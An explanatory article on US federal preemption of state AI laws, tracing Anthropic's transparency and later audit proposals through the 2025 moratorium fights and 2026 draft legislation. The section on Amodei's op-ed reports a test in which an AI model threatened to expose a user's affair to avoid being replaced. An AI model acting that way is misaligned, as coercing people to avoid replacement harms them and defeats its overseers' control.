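# Anthropic's demand for a frontier transparency standard in any federal preemption of state AI laws

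## What preemption is, and what Anthropic asked for in return

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Since June 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has opposed federal attempts to preempt state AI laws unless Congress replaces them with national rules for the most powerful models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Congress has not yet passed one, and large technology companies have pressed for relief from state regulation.

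Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the company's position in an op-ed in June 2025, and Anthropic published its proposed rules a month later. In return for preemption, it asked for a transparency standard that would legally require frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce severe risks, and what their tests found. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described transparency alone as "no longer sufficient" and asked for more.

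### Federal power over state law

The power to preempt comes from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" regardless of state law. *Federal Preemption* (2019), a Congressional Research Service primer, divides preemption into express and implied. Preemption is express when Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. Without such a clause, courts can find implied preemption where a state law would, for instance, frustrate Congress's purpose, or where federal regulation is so pervasive that it occupies a whole field. That field tends to be small. Courts have read the Atomic Energy Act as displacing state laws on building and running nuclear plants and state laws motivated by fear of radiation, but have left many other state rules for those plants in place.

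A federal rule can set a floor or a ceiling for state laws. To set a floor, Congress establishes minimum requirements and adds a savings clause, a provision that spares stricter state laws (Duke University, 2022). A ceiling forbids states to go further. Federal law on medical devices sets such a ceiling by barring states from imposing requirements on a device that differ from the federal ones. New York will require frontier AI developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. If Congress set a national deadline of 15 days, New York's shorter deadline would survive under a floor but not under a ceiling.

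Congress has also mixed the two. When food makers asked for national nutrition labels around 1990, Congress wrote tough federal rules and let states enforce them but not change them. In 1967 it overrode state rules on car emissions and let only California seek a waiver. Both cases come from *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a history of how Congress handled earlier technologies. Its main finding is that Congress does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement.

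A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period without putting federal rules in their place. Unless Congress passes such rules later, developers face no AI-specific rules during that period. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is a partial precedent, since it cut back federal regulation of airlines and barred states from filling the gap. But it reached only state rules on "rates, routes, or services", which governments had regulated for decades, and left in place state rules on airport zoning and liability for lost luggage. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) contrasts the act with the moratorium that the House passed in 2025, which would have removed nearly all targeted state AI regulation and "replaced it with nothing". A moratorium may also face a constitutional problem. Fu and Phillips-Robins read Supreme Court precedent to mean that Congress may not bar states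 from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there.

### The framework of July 2025

Anthropic published its proposal on 7 July 2025 in a post, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, with a two-page outline, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*. Axios described the proposal as light-touch in *Anthropic proposes transparency policy framework* (2025), which is fair.

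The duties would apply only to the largest developers. Anthropic wanted lawmakers to identify them by some combination of computing power, computing cost, performance on evaluations, revenue and research spending. It left the thresholds open, but gave examples from its internal discussions: annual revenue of around $100 million, or research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year.

Each covered company would have to write and follow a safety framework, which Anthropic calls a Secure Development Framework. The framework would explain how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Anthropic's outline defines these as threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and significant harm from models that act autonomously against the intentions of their developers and users. This definition doesn't cover a person who uses a model to break into computer systems.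 The company would also have to name a corporate officer responsible for the framework, describe how employees can raise concerns, and keep old versions of the framework for five years.

Most of the remaining requirements concern publication. The company would post the framework on its website, along with a self-certification that it complies. It would also publish a system card, which summarises a model's tests, their results and the safeguards, whenever it released a new model or added a substantial new capability to an old one. It could redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, if it noted and justified each omission.

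The three-line enforcement section would bar developers from making intentionally false or materially misleading statements about their compliance. The attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but Anthropic did not specify the amount. Developers would have 30 days to correct a violation.

The ban on false statements also helps protect whistleblowers. Whistleblower laws commonly protect employees who report violations of the law. California's general statute, for example, protects a worker who has reasonable cause to believe that information reveals a legal violation. A developer that quietly abandons a voluntary safety plan may have broken no law, so an engineer who reports it may have no protection. Under Anthropic's proposal, the developer must certify that it follows its plan, and a knowingly false certification is illegal. An engineer who reports one is reporting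 a legal violation, so existing protections apply without Congress having to write new ones.

Anthropic's proposed standard lets the developer decide which tests to run, what counts as a bad result and what to do about one. No independent evaluator examines the model or checks the certificate. No official can delay or stop a release, so a company that published an alarming system card would break no rule if it had followed its own framework. Companies also have no duty to report accidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine sets of frontier AI rules. It found security measures, such as protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), in every set except Anthropic's, and described the omission as surprising.

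The post and the outline also do not mention preemption. Anthropic offered the framework for use "at the federal, state, or international level", but neither document addresses which state laws a federal version should displace, or whether it should be a floor or a ceiling. In July 2025, the company had specified what it wanted from Congress but not how much state law it would accept losing in return.

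Anthropic asked for so little partly because the science was unsettled. It argued that agreed safety standards were months or years away and that evaluation methods go out of date within months, so a law prescribing particular tests would soon require the wrong ones. Disclosure, however, could begin immediately. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already published frameworks like Anthropic's, but they did so voluntarily, and a legal duty would keep them from stopping as their models grew more powerful. Because people disagree about whether and when AI will pose catastrophic risks, the published documents would also give lawmakers evidence for deciding whether to go further.

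The point about withdrawal seems to me-too rivals as much as to Anthropic itself, and it is the strongest of these.

A legal duty would bind both Anthropic and the companies with similar practices, and would require little extra of them while they were publishing anyway. The risk of tests going stale is a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but an agency could update its tests, and an outside auditor could check a developer against its own plan without any fixed tests.

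### The same duties in California and New York

California turned most of this into law within three months. The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to publish a report with each new model. It also bars them from making materially false statements about their compliance or their catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of that wording. New York's governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE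 Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | Anthropic's proposal | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Largest developers; example cut-offs of $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending | Developers with a model trained on over 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Incident reports | None | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
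| Independent evaluators | No mention | Developer discloses how far it used them | Same as SB 53 |
| Whistleblowers | Existing law, by way of the ban on false statements | New protections for safety staff | None |
| Maximum penalty | Unspecified; 30 days to put things right | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

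Both states also require developers to submit regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. New York goes further than California by creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider additional reporting duties.

Earlier versions of both laws were stricter. CSIS recounts that legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and that the RAISE Act lost a similar clause after fierce opposition. SB 53's maximum penalty was once $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Without an auditor, the state depends on insiders to learn whether a company follows its framework, as AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* notes in discussing the whistleblower clauses.

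Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, while trade groups including Chamber for Progress were lobbying against it, as OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53* reported. The company still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but said that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It argued that without the law, competition would give developers a growing incentive to cut back on safety work and disclosure. It also wanted to go further than the bill by requiring more detail about tests and giving regulators the power to update the rules.

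Anthropic also worried, with good reason, that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models. According to CSIS, as of May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. None of Anthropic's models are on that list, although the company treats itself as covered by SB 53. The list may be incomplete because outside estimates of training compute are rough.

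In December 2025, days before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the framework the law required. The document covers weapons risks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control and cyber offence, which the July outline had left out. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of best practice. In the same post, it again asked Congress for a federal transparency law "to ensure consistency across the country", but did not ask it to strike down SB 53. It restated its July proposal with one addition, a ban on punishing employees who report violations.

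### What a state would give up

If Congress had enacted the July 2025 framework as written and made it a ceiling, California would have lost its incident reports, its summaries of internal risks and its dedicated whistleblower protections, and developers would have gained a 30-day grace period. People in other states would have gained less than it might seem, because they can read the safety frameworks that companies post online to satisfy California. The federal law would have added federal enforcement and some protection against a state weakening or repealing its own law. With a floor, California would have lost nothing, but developers would not have gotten a single national rulebook, which is the main thing they want from preemption.

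States would also lose the chance to try stricter rules, as Illinois has since done by requiring outside audits in its SB 315. How much that matters depends on the quality of the federal rule, and the record is mixed. The nutrition labelling law was strong enough to satisfy many who had feared weak federal rules. But less than a month after Vermont's labelling requirement for genetically modified food took effect, President Obama signed a law that replaced it with what Fu and Phillips-Robins call "a far weaker federal standard".

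There is still a good case for federal rules on frontier developers. These developers sell the same models nationwide, and the federal government has expertise in weapons and national security that states would struggle to build. Fu and Phillips-Robins regard transparency as a natural place for Congress to start, though they see value in letting states experiment first. They did not find the feared chaos of conflicting state laws. States passed 107 AI laws in 2024, but most were narrow, covering matters such as sexual deepfakes and political advertising. The more closely the RAISE Act follows SB 53, the less a developer gains when one federal law replaces both.

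Bullock, a legal scholar, would limit preemption to the matters Congress actually regulates. A federal law with transparency duties and whistleblower protections for frontier developers could displace the matching sections of SB 53 and similar state provisions. It should not displace state laws on self-driving cars, which it would not address. Bullock argues that nobody can tell in advance which problems a young technology will create, or which level of government should handle them. If Congress had barred states from regulating electricity in the technology's first decade, federal officials would have ended up licensing electricians.

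Bullock does allow looser trades. The essay praises a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball for a federal transparency law slightly stronger than the state ones, in exchange for three years of preemption in four areas, including algorithmic pricing and algorithmic discrimination. That is hard to reconcile with the matching principle, since a frontier transparency law does not regulate pricing. Bullock likes the proposal because it specifies the laws it would displace and has an end date.

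The order in which Congress acts also matters. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that federal regulation is most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule. If Congress blocks the state laws first and promises a federal standard later, the industry loses that fear and much of its reason to accept a standard. Supporters of early preemption reply that bad state rules can become entrenched, and that a polarised Congress may not manage to pass a series of narrow bills. Bullock takes both points seriously but thinks the existing state laws impose no significant burden on developers, and would keep any preemption short. Even three years may be too long, since OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT three years before Bullock's essay appeared.

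## The 2025 attempts to block state AI laws

President Trump's allies in Congress tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, first through the budget bill and then through the annual defense bill. Both attempts failed, and in December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws instead. Anthropic intervened most clearly during the first attempt, when Amodei set out the terms on which the company would accept preemption.

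### The ten-year moratorium

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, came up with the idea of the moratorium. House Republicans put it into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending package, which the House passed on 22 May 2025. The text, reprinted in Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems included any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis whose scores or recommendations materially influence a human decision, so the ban would have applied to much more than chatbots.

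The moratorium had two exceptions. A state could still enforce a law whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to adopt, provided the law put no substantive requirement on AI that it did not also put on comparable systems, and charged only reasonable fees. It could also enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on civil penalties and would have fitted neither exception. California could still have passed SB 53, but it could not have enforced the law until 2035.

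In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed other laws at risk, including several cities' bans on rent-setting software and laws letting consumers in 17 states opt out of automated profiling. Victims of sexual deepfakes would have lost the right to sue under state AI laws, though prosecutors could still have brought criminal charges. The moratorium might also have blocked Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects performers' voices from AI imitation.

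In the Senate, the moratorium was subject to the Byrd Rule, which restricts provisions in budget bills that are not mainly about the budget. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans held 53 seats. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. States would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to stay eligible for additional funds from BEAD, a federal broadband programme. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this version.

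Cruz said the condition applied only to $500 million of new money. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee replied that it could apply to the whole $42.45 billion programme, because the text referred to the entire broadband statute. They said the text also allowed the government to withdraw money already committed and reissue it with the condition attached. If they were right, a state that enforced a deepfake law could lose its broadband grant.

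### Amodei's op-ed and its critics

Senate Republicans released that text on 5 June 2025, the day *The New York Times* published Amodei's op-ed. Amodei called the motives behind the moratorium understandable, since a patchwork of inconsistent state laws could be burdensome and weaken the United States against China. But he called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument". He thought that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that without a federal plan the moratorium would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

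The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes the essay at length, including its main example of a risk. In one of Anthropic's tests, its newest model had access to a user's emails, which showed that the user planned to replace it. The model threatened to reveal the user's affair unless the user dropped the plan. Anthropic had published such results voluntarily, and Amodei wanted the law to require companies to publish them.

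Under Amodei's alternative, Congress and the White House would write a transparency standard requiring developers to publish their testing policies, their plans for reducing risks, and the steps they took in response to test results before release. Until then, states could pass their own laws, but Amodei wanted these to be "narrowly focused on transparency" and to give way once a national standard existed. So he accepted preemption of state disclosure laws a month before Anthropic published its framework, which does not mention preemption.

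Free-market critics thought this was still too much regulation. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that established firms often ask for rules that keep rivals out, and that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei succeeded. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the magazine that the blackmail test was "very contrived". He also said that 50 state transparency laws would be a burden and might even make models harder to understand. Mittelsteadt supported a national transparency rule, which was Amodei's main proposal, but disagreed with him about what states should do until there was one.

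Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made a better objection. Chilson wrote that the leading state bills went well beyond transparency, with audit requirements and in some cases criminal penalties, so the real choice was between a federal rule limited to transparency and much more intrusive state regimes. Illinois's later audit requirement shows that Chilson was right about where some states were heading. But the moratorium contained no federal transparency rule, so anyone who wanted such a rule in place of the state regimes had the same reason as Amodei to oppose the bill.

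The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, attacked the op-ed from the side of stricter regulation. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, welcomed Amodei's opposition to the moratorium but feared that it would be followed by a weak federal disclosure law, written by the industry, that barred states from doing more. They pointed to Washington state, where tech companies facing calls to ban police use of facial recognition endorsed regulation, and Microsoft backed a law that made audits optional. They agreed with Amodei that disclosure was urgent, but also wanted testing before release and outright bans on the worst uses.

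This worry applied directly to the terms of the op-ed, under which state laws would give way to the federal standard.

### How the Senate struck the moratorium

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, publicly backed the moratorium. Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called it the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Google and OpenAI had also expressed support for Congress taking AI regulation away from the states, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and OpenAI had proposed that any federal requirements be voluntary.

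Most of the influential opponents were Republicans. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) describes weeks of pressure from conservative governors, state legislators, think tanks and activists who distrusted large technology companies. One activist, Mike Davis, urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to call their senators, and texted Trump advising him to stay neutral. The Heritage Foundation, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties opposed the measure. Outside the party, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safety laws, helped organise more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators. Labour unions, religious organisations and children's groups also opposed it.

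Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the decisive senator. At the end of June she agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted laws on matters such as children's online safety and artists' voices, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Advocacy groups warned that Tennessee could still lose its protections for children and artists under this condition. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in moving to strike the whole provision.

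Senator Blackburn said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed preemptive federal laws on children's online safety and privacy. Anthropic also wanted federal rules first, but the frontier transparency standard it sought would have met none of Blackburn's concerns.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, a result the Senate Press Gallery (2025) logged at 4:24 a.m. on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it, and even Cruz voted to strike it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a day earlier the compromise had looked as if it might pass. In *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) accepts Chilson's explanation that Republican leaders arranged a nearly unanimous vote to save face once the provision was certain to fail. He adds that Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle.

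Anthropic was probably a minor member of this coalition. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) credits officials and advocacy groups and does not mention the company, while AP says only that "some tech companies" opposed the measure. Anthropic's main argument, about catastrophic risk, also played little part in the public debate. Mowshowitz, who shares that concern, found that almost nobody had raised it publicly. Republican opponents talked about children, copyright, privacy and bias against conservatives.

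On 4 July, Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium, and Anthropic published its transparency framework three days later. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was already promising to try again, and according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*, he still expected "state preemption in the end".

### The regulatory capture charge

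By October, California had enacted SB 53 with Anthropic's endorsement. On 14 October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark posted on X that AI was a "real and mysterious creature". Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

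Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Sacks was accusing Anthropic of frightening governments into writing strict rules that Anthropic could easily meet but startups and open-source developers could not. He repeated the charge in 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). By then, Anthropic was asking for much more than disclosure.

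Amodei answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said that Anthropic had opposed one amendment in the budget bill because it "would have blocked any action without offering a federal alternative". He repeated the company's case for SB 53 and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the law's $500 million revenue threshold, which it supported to protect startups. He said that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He responded to the argument that state laws would help China win the AI race by saying that the real danger was selling China advanced American chips.

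Some of Anthropic's peers took its side, including the investor Reid Hoffman, who defended the company publicly (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

The reply is a good answer to the claim about startups, at least for SB 53. The law's main duties all apply to Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at $7 billion a year, but none apply to a startup below the threshold. Anthropic also seems unlikely to have been the main cause of a "frenzy", since most state AI laws had little to do with frontier developers.

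But the exemption answers only part of the charge. Anthropic was asking for a law modelled on its own practices, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a large rival with different ones, and the burden on a growing company could rise if legislators later added duties or lowered the threshold. How much this matters depends on what compliance costs. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025) reported that Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, said even industry groups lobbying against the bill had put the cost to a tech giant at one extra employee. The bill still carried fines of up to $30 million at the time. Bores had an obvious interest in a low number, but if the estimate is even roughly right, disclosure laws are a poor way to shut out competitors, and mandatory audits would be more effective.

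### The defense bill

On 18 November 2025 Trump called on Congress to replace "50 State Regulatory Regimes" with one federal standard, in the annual defense bill or in a separate law. The defense bill was attractive because Congress has to pass it. Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the effort. Bloomberg's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reports that they were trying to head off regulation especially in New York and California.

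Belanger describes the provision as another ten-year block on state laws, but Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that some of the proposals in circulation would have replaced state rules with "a narrow set of federal standards". The ten-year block would have failed Anthropic's test, while the federal standards might have passed, depending on whether they included disclosure duties for frontier developers.

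Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had all argued for a federal standard that would preempt state laws. Anthropic shared this broad position but disagreed with them over what the standard had to contain and whether states should lose their powers before it existed. Amodei had opposed a moratorium that came with no standard, while Google, Meta and Microsoft had backed it.

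Some of the industry's leaders were also spending heavily on elections. Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donated to Leading the Future, a political group that wants a federal framework in place of state laws. The group planned to spend millions of dollars to keep Bores out of Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which received money from donors concerned about AI safety, was its main opponent in what Forbes called a $150 million lobbying war.

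Opposition formed faster than it had in the spring. By 24 November, 280 state lawmakers had signed a letter against the provision, according to MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025). Two days later, a group of House members wrote to the congressional leaders. The Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas also objected, as did members of the House and Senate defense committees, which were negotiating the bill. On 2 December, Scalise conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and said supporters would look for another.

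Anthropic does not appear to have made any public statement on the provision. Amodei was in Washington on 4 December, two days after Scalise gave up on the provision, to meet Trump administration officials and senators from both parties. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, reported that they discussed AI policy and export controls, and that Amodei was trying to mend relations with the White House. Anthropic may have kept quiet to avoid straining those relations over a fight its side was already winning, but this is a guess.

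### The executive order

A draft executive order against state AI laws leaked on 20 November. Republicans in Congress persuaded Trump to hold it back while they looked for a bill to which they could add preemption. After they failed to get it into the defense bill, Trump signed the final order on 11 December, and the Federal Register published it five days later as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

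An executive order instructs federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a state law or give the agencies powers that Congress has not granted. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025) notes that Trump's order lacks the force of law and depends on agencies to carry it out. SB 53 still took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order, and New York went ahead with the RAISE Act.

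The president could still direct federal lawyers and federal money against the states. The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. It suggested arguing mainly that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. The Justice Department could have brought such cases without the order, and IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI* judged that the order was unlikely to change their outcomes.

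The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of their broadband money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". This revived a threat that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI* points out that Cruz had tried to write the funding condition into law, which suggests that existing law did not allow it.

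One part of the order resembled Anthropic's proposal. It instructed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Trump left the contents of the standard open, and the FCC did not have to start until 90 days after the Commerce list, which could mean June 2026. Tech Policy Press argues that the FCC has no authority over AI companies because Congress gave it power over only certain communications services. If so, a court would probably strike down both the standard and any preemption based on it. Anthropic had asked for the standard to come from Congress, which does have the power to preempt state laws.

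The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Lawyers could make the same First Amendment argument against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and equally against a federal transparency law of the kind Anthropic wanted.

The only state law Trump singled out was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. He claimed in the order that the ban might force AI models to give false answers to avoid treating protected groups differently. He asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal prohibition on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require a model to alter truthful output. A court case over the Colorado law followed in April 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence*,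 written before the case, reports that experts at a January briefing for state legislators thought the order created administrative obstacles for states and would itself probably end up in court. The Colorado law concerns discrimination in decisions about people, so it does not overlap with the frontier rules Anthropic sought.

Trump also conceded that a lasting solution had to come from Congress. The order directed Sacks and his science adviser to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws but spare those on child safety, data centres and governments' own use of AI. These exemptions covered some of the concerns that had turned Republicans against the moratorium, but the order gave no such protection to state laws on catastrophic risk. The White House released its legislative framework in March 2026, and Anthropic renewed its request for a federal transparency law later that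 month.

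## The 2026 bills and Anthropic's higher price

The White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 made recommendations to Congress but included no bill text. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models or otherwise placing undue burdens on AI. States would have kept their general laws, such as those against fraud and those protecting children, along with zoning for data centres and rules for their own use of AI. None of these exceptions would have preserved SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as still sceptical of strict requirements for companies, so a bill that the White House favoured was unlikely to meet Anthropic's condition.

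Anthropic had changed the debate in April by announcing Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how Trump officials who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks began to consider licensing models before release. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, had been looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, citing Mythos as a reason.

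### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 the two representatives released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft, to get comments before introducing a bill. Much of it dealt with education, research and the workforce. The frontier section resembled SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue threshold, duty to publish and follow a safety framework, and deadlines for reporting incidents.

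The draft went beyond SB 53 by requiring outside audits. Each large developer would hire an independent evaluator to check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license the evaluators. Developers could face fines of up to $1 million a day, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. Both the federal government and state attorneys general could go to court.

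In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model for three years. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but preempt a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft itself makes no such distinction. California would lose SB 53 either way, though its attorney general could enforce the federal replacement. The training data law would be only partly replaced, because smaller developers would no longer have to disclose anything.

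Bullock thought the draft would reach much further than these examples. Courts interpreting similar clauses have looked at what a state law does as well as what it names. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law barred the state from doing. By the same reasoning, the draft might preempt a state law on chatbots and children if companies could comply only by retraining their models. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly preempt Texas's ban on developing AI systems with the intent of producing child sexual abuse material.

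Even so, Bullock called the draft's frontier rules the best yet proposed at the federal level. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, and its law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules, so auditors may compete to be lenient. A federal licensing body could prevent that and set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, which California cannot do when a company such as xAI publishes a bare one. But the draft left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate. Bullock concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, but would have accepted one that replaced only the state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports.

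The draft had little support elsewhere. In the *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), the Democratic co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy declined to support it, saying that it did not "meet the enormity of the moment". The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and a flight attendants' union gave it a "hard no", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the audits, saying they could expose trade secrets.

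On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter". The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* noted that the draft contained no protections for children, which Obernolte wanted to handle in a separate bill. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium because of this issue, was promoting a rival framework with strict child safeguards.

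Several critics accepted the federal rules but opposed preempting state laws in exchange for them. A coalition letter published by Demand Progress, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), argued that Congress could pass the draft's useful parts at any time and "should not have to buy them" with preemption. That is true in principle, but Obernolte had insisted on preemption from the start, and a Republican House probably would not have taken up mandatory audits without it.

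### Anthropic's terms of June 2026

Anthropic published its new position on 10 June, six days after the draft came out. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards*, pointed out that the company would need Trump's support. This was awkward because the government had blacklisted Anthropic on national security grounds after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

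In an essay released the same day, Amodei explained why he no longer thought transparency was enough. Anthropic had asked only for disclosure while the form of the risks was still unclear, and Mythos convinced him that it was time to go further. He now wanted rules modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, under which frontier models would be tested and the government could block or reverse the release of those that failed.

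Amodei's main evidence was a product of his own company, which is open to objection, but the government evidently took the danger seriously too. On 12 June the Commerce Department, which had no law designed for the purpose, used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a model of the same class. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public.

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its Advanced AI Framework. They differ from its July 2025 proposal on nearly every point.

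| | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | The largest; example cut-offs of $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending | Those training models with over 10^25 operations that also have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful autonomous behaviour | Biological weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of control; automated research that worsens the other three |
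| Public documents | Safety framework and system cards | The same, plus a risk report at least every six months |
| Incident reports | None | Within 15 days |
| Outside evaluation | None | Regular review by at least one independent evaluator, starting within six months of enactment |
| Security | None | A security programme and regular penetration tests |
| Penalties | Unspecified civil penalties; 30 days to correct a violation | Civil penalties that rise with repeated violations and with global revenue |
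| Power to block a model | None | Several options, up to restricting models already released |

The lower computing threshold would cover models that the California and New York laws miss, but in other respects the new terms are less strict than existing state law. If Congress copied Anthropic's 15-day deadline for incident reports and preempted the shorter state deadlines, governments would learn of some accidents later.

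The evaluator is the most important addition. It would see the unredacted risk report, test the developer's most capable models and publish its own review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. It would not be allowed to have a financial interest in the developer. Anthropic admits that there is not yet a mature market for such evaluators, and worries that companies would choose the most lenient one. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the highly rated ones to developers at random.

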